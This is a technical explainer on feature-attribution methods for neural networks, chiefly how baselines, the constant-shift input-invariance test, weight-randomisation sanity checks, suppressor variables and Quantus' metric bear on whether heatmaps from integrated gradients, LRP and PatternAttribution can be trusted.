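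The remedy works only if the user computes the mean from the shifted data, since a mean stored from the old data leaves the shift in place. Each pixel also needs its own mean, because subtracting one number from the whole image, or one per colour channel, removes only a shift that is uniform over the image or the channel. Finally, the explanation has to stop at the centred pixels. If the network itself subtracts the mean and the user carries the z-rule down to the raw pixels, the subtracted mean acts like part of the bias and the scores depend on the raw values again.

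Centring also changes the explanation in network 1, because the user is now comparing the input with the average image instead of with black. With a mean of (0.5, 0.5), the example input becomes (0, −0.5), and gradient times input gives (0, −0.5) instead of (1, 0).

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes the same change in the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection that is a standard example of chaos. In the original coordinates, zero is an unstable resting point outside the set of states the system settles into, and the scores explain departures from that point. After standardisation, zero is the average state, which is more relevant to a forecaster, though the system may never be in that state either.

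### Compared with what?

There is a good case that failures on the constant-shift test are blamed on the wrong thing. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that attribution is undefined until someone picks a baseline, even for a linear model without a constant term. In such a model, wᵢxᵢ is feature i's contribution to the prediction compared with an input of zero, and any other baseline x̂ gives an equally valid contribution of wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ).

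Zero can be exactly the comparison someone wants, such as a black pixel, a word missing from a sentence, or a month without rain. Climate scientists often store temperatures as anomalies, or differences from the long-term average, so zero is a normal month. A user who cares about one of these comparisons has a good reason to choose zero. On this view, the heatmaps of networks 1 and 2 differ only because Kindermans and colleagues didn't convert the reference when the encoding changed. Even the black baseline's failure with the checkered box comes from this mistake, since the new encoding represents black as a checkered box.

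This argument has a precedent in economics. Cost-sharing theory is about how to divide a joint cost among customers according to what each demanded. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, consider an axiom called scale invariance, under which the shares don't depend on the units used to measure each good. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, extended the theory to changes between any two points. They adopted a stronger axiom, affine scale invariance, which they credit to Sprumont and Wang and under which the choice of zero point doesn't matter either. Cost sharing always starts from zero demand, which is the same in any unit, but a variable such as temperature has no such natural starting point.

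To state the axiom, let r be the starting point and s the end point, and re-encode one variable xⱼ as c·xⱼ + d, with c positive. Let g be the function that undoes the re-encoding and then applies f. If r′ and s′ are the re-encoded points, the scores z must satisfy

z(r, s, f) = z(r′, s′, g)

Setting c = 1 and d = mⱼ, and repeating this for every pixel, gives the condition that the reference moves with the data. Integrated gradients also satisfies the axiom for other values of c, because the distance from the baseline is multiplied by c and the slope is divided by c.

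Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, applied the affine scale invariance axiom to machine learning. They showed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies it along with four other axioms and some technical conditions. Their proof first uses this axiom to re-encode the features so that the baseline becomes zero. Zero is harmless there because the baseline is chosen before the features are re-encoded.

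Baseline Shapley also satisfies the axiom. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, in every possible order, and gives each feature the average change in the output that its switch causes. Because it uses only these two values for each feature, its attributions stay the same even under nonlinear re-encodings, such as storing the square of each pixel's brightness, as long as the user re-encodes the baseline too. The attributions from integrated gradients generally change, because a straight path between two images in one encoding is curved in the other.

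A method that measures from zero can't get around the axiom by subtraction. One might compute a heatmap for the image and another for the reference, both from zero, and take the difference. Sun and Sundararajan reject this approach because it breaks affine scale invariance. For gradient times input, a shift would change the difference by

m ⊙ (gradient at x − gradient at x₀)

which is zero only where the two gradients agree or the shift is zero.

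### Who chooses zero?

The defence works well for integrated gradients, where the user can move the baseline. It works less well for gradient times input and the z-rule, which have no baseline setting, and users who don't know that these methods have a reference point can't translate it. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that these methods assume a baseline of zero unless someone modifies them, often without the user knowing, and that geoscience papers typically didn't discuss the baseline.

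Even when a method lets users choose the baseline, many keep the default. *GANMEX*, a paper on generating baselines for image classifiers, says that most work treats the choice as an afterthought and usually defaults to a uniform image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline "often pathological" because the path from it can start far from any realistic input, where training doesn't constrain the gradients. A large input shift makes this worse if the baseline stays at zero, because it moves the data even further from the start of the path.

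It therefore makes sense to test the whole procedure for input invariance, including the rule that picks the reference. Integrated gradients passes with a per-pixel mean but fails with a default of zero, and the z-rule passes on centred data but fails on raw data. Zero is a sound choice when it represents a baseline the user would have chosen anyway and the encoding keeps that baseline at zero. Normalisation can move it. In a rainfall model, for example, zero originally means no rain, but it means average rain once the mean has been subtracted.

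A meaningful zero can still be a poor reference. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give it a score of zero because it equals the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues describe gradient times input and LRP, which have the same problem, as "ignorant to zero input".

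Any single reference point has a blind spot like this. With a black baseline, integrated gradients can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale, and with a mean baseline it can't highlight pixels equal to the mean. If the reference shifts with the data, the blind spot at least stays on the same colour.

### Comparing baselines on photographs

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on Inception V4, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs with over 80% accuracy. They tried several alternatives to a constant colour. By the condition above, these handle constant shifts as follows, ignoring small effects at the image's edges and assuming that any random draws are the same for both networks:

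| Baseline | Uniform shift | Shift that varies across the image |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred copy of the image | passes | fails |
| Most distant image within the pixel range | passes if the range moves | needs a range for each pixel |
| Uniform random noise | passes if the range moves | needs a range for each pixel |
| Gaussian noise around the image | passes | passes, unless cut off at a fixed range |
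| Training images (expected gradients) | passes | passes |

The blurred copy fails because blurring the shifted image also blurs the shift. If the shift were a checkered box, the box would become a grey smear in the blurred copy but stay sharp in the image, so the difference between the two would contain the box's edges.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested which baselines identify the pixels that the network relies on. They computed heatmaps for 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with mean values or a blurred version, and measured how fast the output for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline matched them only when the replacement was also blurred, which suggests that baselines score better in this test when they resemble the replacement. In another test, they removed a box around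 the heatmap's centre of mass. All the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random scores, possibly because the objects tend to be in the middle of the picture.

They didn't name a best reference point. Replacing pixels creates images unlike any the network has seen, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar. Averaging over training images also takes more samples to converge than using a single baseline, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that this averaging often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background.

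### Comparing baselines on climate maps

Mamalakis and colleagues used a case where the baselines have clear meanings. They trained a small network on 70 of 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network took a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and estimated the global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations, which leaves out natural variation. Its average error on the other ten simulations was about 0.07 °C. They then explained a single estimate, 15.4 °C for 2022, against four baselines.

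| Baseline | Network's output for it | Sum of the scores | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

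With a zero baseline, the heatmap shows why the Earth isn't at freezing point, which is mostly because of heat stored at low and middle latitudes. This is correct but of little use to someone who studies global warming. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the heatmap shows why 2022 is warmer than the nineteenth century, and it highlights the Himalayas, which hardly stood out with the zero baseline. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the heatmap with the 2025 baseline didn't highlight it, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard this natural variation.

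The study uses one map and one nearly linear network. In a linear model, the formula wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) already guarantees that different baselines will give different heatmaps. The study is therefore better read as a demonstration of how much the question set by the baseline matters than as a test of which baseline is best. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave almost identical heatmaps whenever they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines, because a reader may mistake a difference in the question for a disagreement between the methods.

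They consider the choice simpler for classifiers because the classes already provide a comparison. One baseline should be enough, provided it contains no evidence for any class.

### Recent work on choosing a baseline

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, developed that idea for two-class classifiers. Their baseline must lie within the range of the data and on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. They choose the closest such point to the input. To find points on the boundary, their algorithm starts from a sample and repeatedly steps towards randomly chosen examples of the class that currently has the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5. They tested it only on synthetic data, the most complex of which were simulated brain images with 5,290 features,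 53 of them informative.

This baseline passes the constant-shift test because the boundary and the samples shift together, so the distances between them stay the same. It is sensitive to units, though, because "closest" depends on how each feature is scaled. Morasso and colleagues also count the positive scores as an advantage. For a linear classifier, the scores are positive by construction, because the closest boundary point is the root that LRP's w²-rule uses. This makes the scores proportional to the squared weights, so an input that contains no signal can still get a positive score.

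Other recent work avoids relying on one baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes three approaches from earlier research: averaging over baselines, constructing sets of them, and weighting the candidates. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection, ran integrated gradients with two baselines to check how stable the results were. One was zero, meaning no signal, and the other was random noise with the mean and variance of the training data.

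Zero sometimes does well in these comparisons. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tried four baselines on a text classifier: a zero vector, the mean, the mask token and the padding token. The choice made little difference to how well the scores identified the words that mattered. Zero consistently did better than the mask token when the baselines were judged by the model's output for the baseline itself.

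## Does passing the test make an explanation correct?

A method that returned the same heatmap for every image and every network would pass the constant-shift test. A rule that divides the output equally among all the pixels would also pass, and it satisfies completeness too. Input invariance is therefore at most a necessary condition for a correct explanation. It excludes heatmaps that depend on the pixel scale, but a method can pass and still produce heatmaps that have little to do with how the network reached its output.

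### Randomising the weights

The constant-shift test changes a network without changing its behaviour, so the heatmap should stay the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues instead ruined the network and checked whether the heatmap changed.

In their main experiment, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and moving towards the input until all the weights were random. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others unchanged. In a separate experiment, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks included Inception v3 (a large ImageNet classifier) and small classifiers for MNIST and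 Fashion MNIST.

The gradient's heatmaps changed substantially in these tests. Guided Backprop passes the constant-shift test, but its heatmaps hardly changed however much of the network was random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later reported a bug in the code that had kept Guided Backprop's heatmaps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. But their own Guided Backprop heatmaps also stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, which determines the predicted class.

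Results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With signs included, the rank correlation between scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Heatmaps of the absolute values stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. Both methods multiply by the input, so the black background in MNIST images scores zero whatever the weights are. An analyst could easily mistake the heatmap of a network trained on shuffled labels for a sensible explanation.

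### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in most methods that replace the gradient's backward pass with rules of their own, and worked out why. The z⁺-rule passes relevance down in non-negative shares. Each layer's shares form a matrix, and the heatmap comes from multiplying these matrices together. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which can be written as cγᵀ. For any starting vector v,

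cγᵀv = (γᵀv) × c

The part in brackets is a single number, so the relevance from the upper layers can only change the strength of the pattern c or reverse its sign. Rescaling the heatmap for display then removes the difference in strength.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 75% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 25% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, it becomes (0.75, 0.25) after one layer, (0.625, 0.375) after two and (0.5005, 0.4995) after ten. If it starts at the second neuron, the numbers are reversed, so after ten layers the two cases are almost identical. The z-rule can prevent this convergence because it allows negative shares. With shares of 150% and −50%, the relevance after three layers is (4.5, −3.5) if it starts at the first neuron and (−3.5, 4.5) if it starts at the second.

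Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by sending pairs of random relevance vectors down from a late layer and computing the cosine similarity of the results. They used 200 images on each of three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for the small CIFAR-10 images. The similarity rose to at least 0.99 for every method except the z-rule and DeepLIFT, with weaker convergence for the αβ-rule with α = 5 on VGG-16. Even on the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was within a millionth of 1. They also used each method to explain a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, and the converging methods gave nearly the same heatmap for both.

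PatternAttribution converged too, though more slowly. When Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16's last layer, its heatmap changed sign but kept its pattern. The theorem doesn't apply here because the products of weights and pattern entries can be negative, so their explanation is less complete. They instead used a single set of patterns for VGG-16 to show that one direction dominates in the matrices, and they acknowledge that this argument is empirical.

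Mixing LRP rules, with the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, helps only partly. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the heatmaps, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker while the details within them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination didn't solve the problem.

The constant-shift test can't detect any of this, because it examines only the step from the first hidden layer to the pixels. The results of the two kinds of test can even be opposite:

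| Method | Constant shift | Pattern depends on later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same heatmap for everything | passes | no |
| Gradient | passes | yes |
| Guided Backprop | passes | hardly |
| z-rule | fails | yes |
| zᴮ-rule, then z⁺-rule | passes if the bounds move | hardly |
| PatternAttribution | passes with fixed patterns | hardly |
| DeepLIFT | passes if the reference moves | yes |

The LRP combination that Montavon and colleagues recommended in their tutorial does not fail under an input shift as the z-rule does, but its z⁺-rule layers lose the information about which class the explanation is for.

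### A theory that permits almost any heatmap

Sixt and Landgraf concluded that deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind these rules, excludes very little and so does not rule out such behaviour. A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. The usual rules do not ensure this.

One experiment used 1,000 random inputs and an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. For the γ-rule, a later LRP rule that favours positive contributions, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. The theory requires 100%, and the z-rule, w²-rule and z⁺-rule also fell short of that. At 13.9% of the γ-rule's root points, the network's output was the same as at the input, so the difference between the two points can't explain the output.

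A second problem arises when root points move with the input, as PatternAttribution's do. A layer's relevance then includes a term for how the root point in the layer above changes with small changes in that layer's input. The theory sets no useful limit on this term, so someone could choose root points to justify any heatmap. When Kindermans and colleagues introduced PatternAttribution, they had noticed a related freedom for linear neurons, where almost any direction, even a random one, can be rescaled into a valid rule.

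Sixt and Landgraf also re-examined a result that seemed to support the z⁺-rule. Leila Arras and others had tested saliency methods on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and the rule did well at highlighting the object each question was about. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, with 93.5% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question moved the highlighted region, but asking for an explanation of a wrong answer barely changed the heatmap. This network combines the question with the image features before its later layers, so the heatmap can highlight the right object without depending on how those layers reach an answer.

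### The case against randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that researchers have read too much into the randomisation results. They agree that a heatmap should depend on the network's parameters, but object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when those parameters are randomised.

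One experiment replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test reversed this order.

A method can score well because its heatmaps are noisy. Researchers often compare heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which depends on the covariance between corresponding patches. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero and so a very low similarity, which counts as the best possible result when the network is random. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so methods based on them have an unfair advantage.

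This means an absurd method could pass both tests by drawing a random picture, using the network's weights as the seed for its random numbers. Networks 1 and 2 have the same weights and would get the same picture, while a network with randomised weights would get a different one.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't respond to it either, whatever the upper layers do. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large. By the formula they derive, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections also carry values around a layer unchanged.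 When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its outputs remained correlated with the original ones.

These are good reasons to use the test only to establish whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, as Binder and colleagues recommend. But they don't refute the convergence result, because the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't depend on SSIM and the comparison between classes doesn't alter the network. Sixt and colleagues also point out that most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class. A method that highlights the object regardless of its class could therefore do well when researchers blur the highlighted regions, which may explain part of the conflict.

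*Sanity Checks* also doesn't settle which methods respond. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradient unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to randomised weights, as was DeepLIFT. Binder and colleagues cite it for another finding, that one method's results can vary greatly between models and tasks.

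### How good are PatternAttribution's heatmaps?

The main evidence for PatternAttribution's quality comes from the paper that introduced it. Kindermans and colleagues ran two tests using VGG-16 and ImageNet, comparing four estimators of the signal in a neuron's input. The identity estimator corresponds to the z-rule, and the filter estimator, which is based on the weights, corresponds to the w²-rule. The other two are the linear pattern and its ReLU version, which they call the two-component estimator.

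Their first test used the correlation measure ρ, which is high when removing the estimated signal from a neuron's input leaves little information about its output. They estimated the patterns on half of the training images, found the strongest remaining correlation on the other half, and calculated ρ on 50,000 validation images. Random directions removed almost no correlation. The weights did somewhat better in the first layer but were close to random directions in higher layers. The two pattern estimators did far better in every layer. Both performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the fully connected layers.

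The second test assessed whole heatmaps. Kindermans and colleagues divided each photograph into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked them by total score. They replaced each of the 100 highest-ranked patches, about a sixth of the image, in turn with its average colour and recorded how the network's probability for its original prediction changed. A faster fall in this probability indicates a better heatmap.

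| Estimator | Result in the patch test | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two-component (published PatternAttribution) | best, by a large margin | generally fails if patterns are re-estimated |
| Identity (z-rule) | second | fails |
| Filter (w²-rule) | third | passes |
| Linear pattern | fourth | passes |
| Random order of patches | worst | not applicable |

The ranking of the heatmaps has little to do with input invariance. The linear pattern passes the test, but its heatmaps were worse than those of the z-rule, which fails. The best heatmaps came from the estimator whose published formula is vulnerable to an input shift. A version of that estimator that uses a true covariance among activating inputs might combine good heatmaps with input invariance, but the comparison doesn't include one.

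The large margin is encouraging, but the method's own developers measured it on only one network. It also doesn't rule out class insensitivity, because replacing the patches that contain the only object in a photograph should lower the network's confidence even if the heatmap would have looked the same for a different class.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Artificial data, unlike photographs, can come with a correct heatmap, at least if researchers agree on what makes an input important. Several benchmarks focus on suppressor variables, which contain no information about the answer on their own but help a model remove noise from other inputs. The second input in the PatternAttribution toy data is a suppressor variable.

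*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. The normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women, but the disease it indicates is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees a high score for sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

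"Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables" proposes that an input can count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. The paper tests saliency methods, including LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, on linear classifiers trained on images that mix a known signal with a distractor and noise. A method should highlight only the pixels that contain the signal. Most of the methods couldn't tell these pixels from suppressors, which contain the distractor but no signal and help the classifier cancel the distractor out.

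A two-feature version makes the reason easy to see. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, let the first feature contain the class, −1 or 1, plus noise. The second contains only noise, which has a correlation of c with the noise in the first. If both noise terms have the same variance, the best classifier has weights proportional to

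(1, −c)

With c = 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 80% as large as the informative feature's. The gradient equals these weights, so it assigns importance to the suppressor even though the gradient method passes the constant-shift test. The z-rule multiplies the weight by the suppressor's value, so it assigns importance to the suppressor whenever that value isn't zero. Wilming and colleagues also show that the suppressor scores above zero when importance is measured as the loss of accuracy after removing a feature or shuffling its values.

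The linear pattern assigns the suppressor exactly zero because the suppressor has no covariance with the classifier's output. PatternAttribution does the same when it uses that pattern. This strongly supports the method on linear problems, where its assumptions hold.

The advantage seems to shrink on harder problems. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) is a set of image tasks, including non-linear ones, in which the correct explanation is the position of a tetromino, a shape made of four squares. The backgrounds can contain suppressors. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), PatternNet and PatternAttribution "have shown weaknesses" on this benchmark. That paper proposes an alternative, PatternLocal, which starts from a simple linear model that approximates the network near one input, rather than estimating a pattern for every neuron. It then transforms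 the linear model's weights to reduce the credit that suppressors receive. The paper tests PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS and on brain scans with artificial lesions.

Another approach is to change the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether removing the correlations between features improves explanations. In the two-feature example, symmetric whitening makes the weights and the pattern point in the same direction, but it does so by mixing some of the signal into the second feature. That feature should then receive credit, although it no longer corresponds to the original measurement.

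### Should a suppressor receive credit?

There is a good argument that it should. The toy neuron computes the first input minus the second, so it outputs 0.5 for the input (2.5, 2). If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output rises to 2.5. A score of zero for that sensor would badly mislead someone who needs to know which sensors the prediction relies on.

The opposing argument is about what readers usually infer from a heatmap. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a high score for a protected attribute such as sex may suggest that the model bases its prediction on that attribute, when the model only removes the attribute's effect on another measurement. The paper also warns that changing a suppressor in the real world may have no effect on the outcome, even though it changes the model's prediction. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about a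 watermark that helps a model remove unwanted variation. This differs from shortcut learning, where a model uses the watermark as evidence for a class, but readers can't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

The proposed definition of importance requires each input to depend on the target, so it can miss inputs that are informative only in combination. Suppose two inputs are each −1 or 1 at random, and the target is their product. Each input alone is independent of the target, but together they determine it, so the definition would call both unimportant. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also stresses that combinations of variables can contain information that none of them has alone. In its causal account of suppression, the target and the suppressor both affect a third variable, and once we know that variable's value, the suppressor gives information about the target. On this view, we need to know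 the causal structure behind the data to interpret the score.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about which inputs the model uses and the other about which inputs carry information about the target. A low score on a suppressor benchmark shows that a method is unreliable for answering the second question, but the method may still describe the network accurately.

We can't use input invariance to determine which of these a heatmap shows. For the toy input, integrated gradients with the mean input as its baseline gives (2.5, −2), and PatternAttribution with a linear pattern gives (0.5, 0). Both sets of scores add up to the output of 0.5 and stay the same under any constant shift, but the second input's score is −2 in one and 0 in the other.

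## How is the test run in practice, and does it carry over to convolutional networks and transformers?

Anyone with a trained classifier can run the constant-shift test with Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations. But Kindermans and colleagues designed the test for a small network in which every first-layer neuron has its own bias. Convolutional networks and transformers are built differently, and in some of them the usual bias correction doesn't cancel the shift, so a method can appear to fail because the test went wrong.

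### The metric in Quantus

In *Quantus*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) sort the library's metrics into six categories, one of which tests whether explanations satisfy axioms such as completeness and input invariance. They compared Quantus with Captum, AIX360 and TorchRay, and found no axiomatic metrics in those three libraries. Quantus added the Input Invariance metric in version 0.3.3, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*.

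To run the test, Quantus corrects the first-layer biases as in network 2 and then computes new heatmaps. A user who already has heatmaps must still supply the function that produced them, because the metric uses it to compute the new ones.

The test returns True or False for each image. Quantus doesn't document a tolerance for comparing the scores, although rounding can make them differ. Subtracting 1 from a pixel value of 0.004 rounds off some of its last digits, so a neuron very close to its threshold can be on in one network and off in the other. Even the plain gradient, which passes in theory, could therefore fail a strict comparison.

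Two optional settings, both off by default, can hide failures. The first takes the absolute value of every score. If the example neuron from earlier, with weights (2, 1), receives two grey pixels, (0.5, 0.5), gradient times input gives (1, 0.5) before a shift of −1 and (−1, −0.5) after it. Both scores change sign, but their absolute values stay the same. The second setting divides each heatmap by its maximum. A shift of −0.25 reduces the same image's scores from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.25), but dividing by the maximum gives (1, 0.5) in both cases.

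The default shift of −1 also covers a different share of the brightness range depending on how the images are scaled. On MNIST images coded from 0 to 1, it covers the whole range from white to black. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* uses photographs normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225 per colour channel, so −1 covers less than a quarter of the range. Since the z-rule's error grows in proportion to the shift, the default gives a weaker test on the photographs.

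### A graded score

The graded score suggested earlier, the size of the change relative to the original heatmap, is more informative than True or False:

d = ‖A(f₂, x + m) − A(f₁, x)‖ / ‖A(f₁, x)‖

A score of 0 means that nothing changed. The cosine similarity between the two heatmaps adds whether the pattern changed or only its strength, since it is 1 when one heatmap is a positive multiple of the other. For the example neuron, the input (0.5, 0) and a shift of −1, the results are:

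| Method | Network 1 | Network 2 | d | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| z-rule, bias included | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 2.24 | −0.71 |
| ε-rule with ε = 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 2.24 | −0.71 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0, bias included | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | undefined |
| zᴮ-rule, bounds left at 0 and 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| zᴮ-rule, bounds moved, positive bias included | (0.5, 0) | (0.14, 0) | 0.71 | 1 |

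Quantus' yes-or-no test would return False for the last five rows, although they fail in different ways. The two zᴮ-rule versions have almost the same d, but the first moves half the credit to the black pixel and the second only makes the heatmap fainter. The ε-rule's scores are smaller than the z-rule's, but so are the originals they are compared with, so it does just as badly.

Any published value of d should come with the size of the shift. For gradient times input and the z-rule in a ReLU network,

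d = ‖m ⊙ g‖ / ‖x ⊙ g‖

where g is the gradient, so a shift of −0.1 would lower the z-rule's 2.24 to 0.22. An image whose original scores are all close to zero can get an enormous d. For a whole dataset it is therefore safer to add up the squared changes and the squared original scores separately, and take the square root of their ratio at the end.

The test also needs a control. The two networks' outputs should agree for every image before anyone compares heatmaps, and the plain gradient should then give a d of about zero. If it doesn't, something is wrong with network 2, or rounding has switched some neurons on or off.

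### Zero padding

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, and the same bias at every position in the image. It is a special case of the layer in the original test, with many weights repeated and many others set to zero. The earlier results about the z-rule and the gradient therefore still hold whenever network 2 cancels the shift, but it often fails to do so at the edges of the image.

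At the edge of an image, the kernel extends past the last pixel, and most networks fill the missing pixels with zeros, which is called zero padding. Take a row of four pixels, (0, 1, 0.5, 0), a kernel of (1, 1, 1) and a bias of 0. Each output is the sum of a pixel and its two neighbours. Subtracting 1 from every pixel lowers the output in the middle of the row by 3, so the bias has to rise by 3 to compensate. At the edge, the kernel covers only two real pixels, and the padding stays at zero. The output there loses 2, gains 3 from the bias and ends up 1 too high.

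| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Network 2, padding still 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Network 2, padding −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

On the original scale, zero padding puts a black frame around the picture. After the shift, zero means white, so network 2 receives the same picture in a white frame. The z-rule has the same problem with zero, but here it affects what the network computes and not just how we explain it.

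The error can make a sound method fail the test. If the bias in the example were −0.75, position 4 would be off in network 1, with a pre-activation of −0.25, and on in network 2, with 0.75. The gradients of the last two pixels would then differ between the networks, which is correct because these two networks respond differently.

There are two exact repairs. The first shifts the padding with the data, from 0 to m. The second keeps the padding at 0 and gives the edge positions their own bias corrections, here 2 instead of 3. Only the first layer needs either repair. Later layers also use padding, but their outputs match once the first layer's do.

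The tutorial notebook runs the metric on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier whose first layer has a 7 × 7 kernel and three pixels of zero padding on each side. The kernel overlaps the padding at about 5% of the layer's output positions. The layer has no bias because the batch normalisation directly after it has one. One can build network 2 by leaving the convolution unchanged and adding w·m to the mean that batch normalisation has stored for each channel. This cancels the shift everywhere except at the edges.

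The notebook tests the Saliency method, which scores pixels by the size of their gradient. Quantus returned True for 19 images and False for one. (The notebook loads only 17 images, so the printed result probably comes from an earlier version.) The notebook includes no explanation for the failure. That one False isn't evidence against the gradient, and the 19 passes are harder to explain. With uncorrected padding, neurons near the border would receive the wrong values in every photograph, so the gradient should change at least slightly in nearly all of them. Perhaps the comparison tolerates small changes, or the library treats the border in some undocumented way.

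Another result in the notebook shows how little information a yes-or-no answer can provide. The completeness metric returns False for all 20 heatmaps, although they appear to come from integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness by design. In practice, the method uses a finite sum, which makes completeness only approximate, and rescaling a heatmap would also break it. Hedström and colleagues warn that such evaluations can depend heavily on the settings.

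### Shifts that vary across the image

The cat is a harder case because all positions in a channel share one bias. If the shift adds 0.3 to a single pixel, the (1, 1, 1) kernel's output rises by 0.3 at the three positions that cover the pixel and stays the same elsewhere, so no single bias can cancel the change.

One exception is a shift that repeats the values 1, −1, 0 along the row, because every window of three pixels then contains one of each and the changes add up to zero. But a real layer has dozens of different kernels, and the shift would have to produce a constant change in the output of every one, which a drawing of a cat won't do.

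To cancel an arbitrary picture, the layer needs a separate bias for each position:

b₂(p) = b₁ − (the kernel's response to m at position p)

For 32 channels and a 28 × 28 image, that means 25,088 biases instead of 32, if the output is the same size as the image. The formula also handles zero padding, because m is absent outside the image. The resulting network computes exactly what network 1 computes, but it is no longer an ordinary convolutional network, and an auditor who looked at the architecture could notice. A dishonest developer could hide m better in the stored mean image that many networks first subtract from their input, because few people would check whether that image contains a faint cat.

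Researchers can run the test without building any of this. They can put a step that subtracts m in front of network 1 and take gradients with respect to the shifted pixels. For LRP, they can run network 1 on the original image, keep the relevance of every first-layer neuron, and use the shifted pixel values only in the final step. This works for any shift, kernel and padding.

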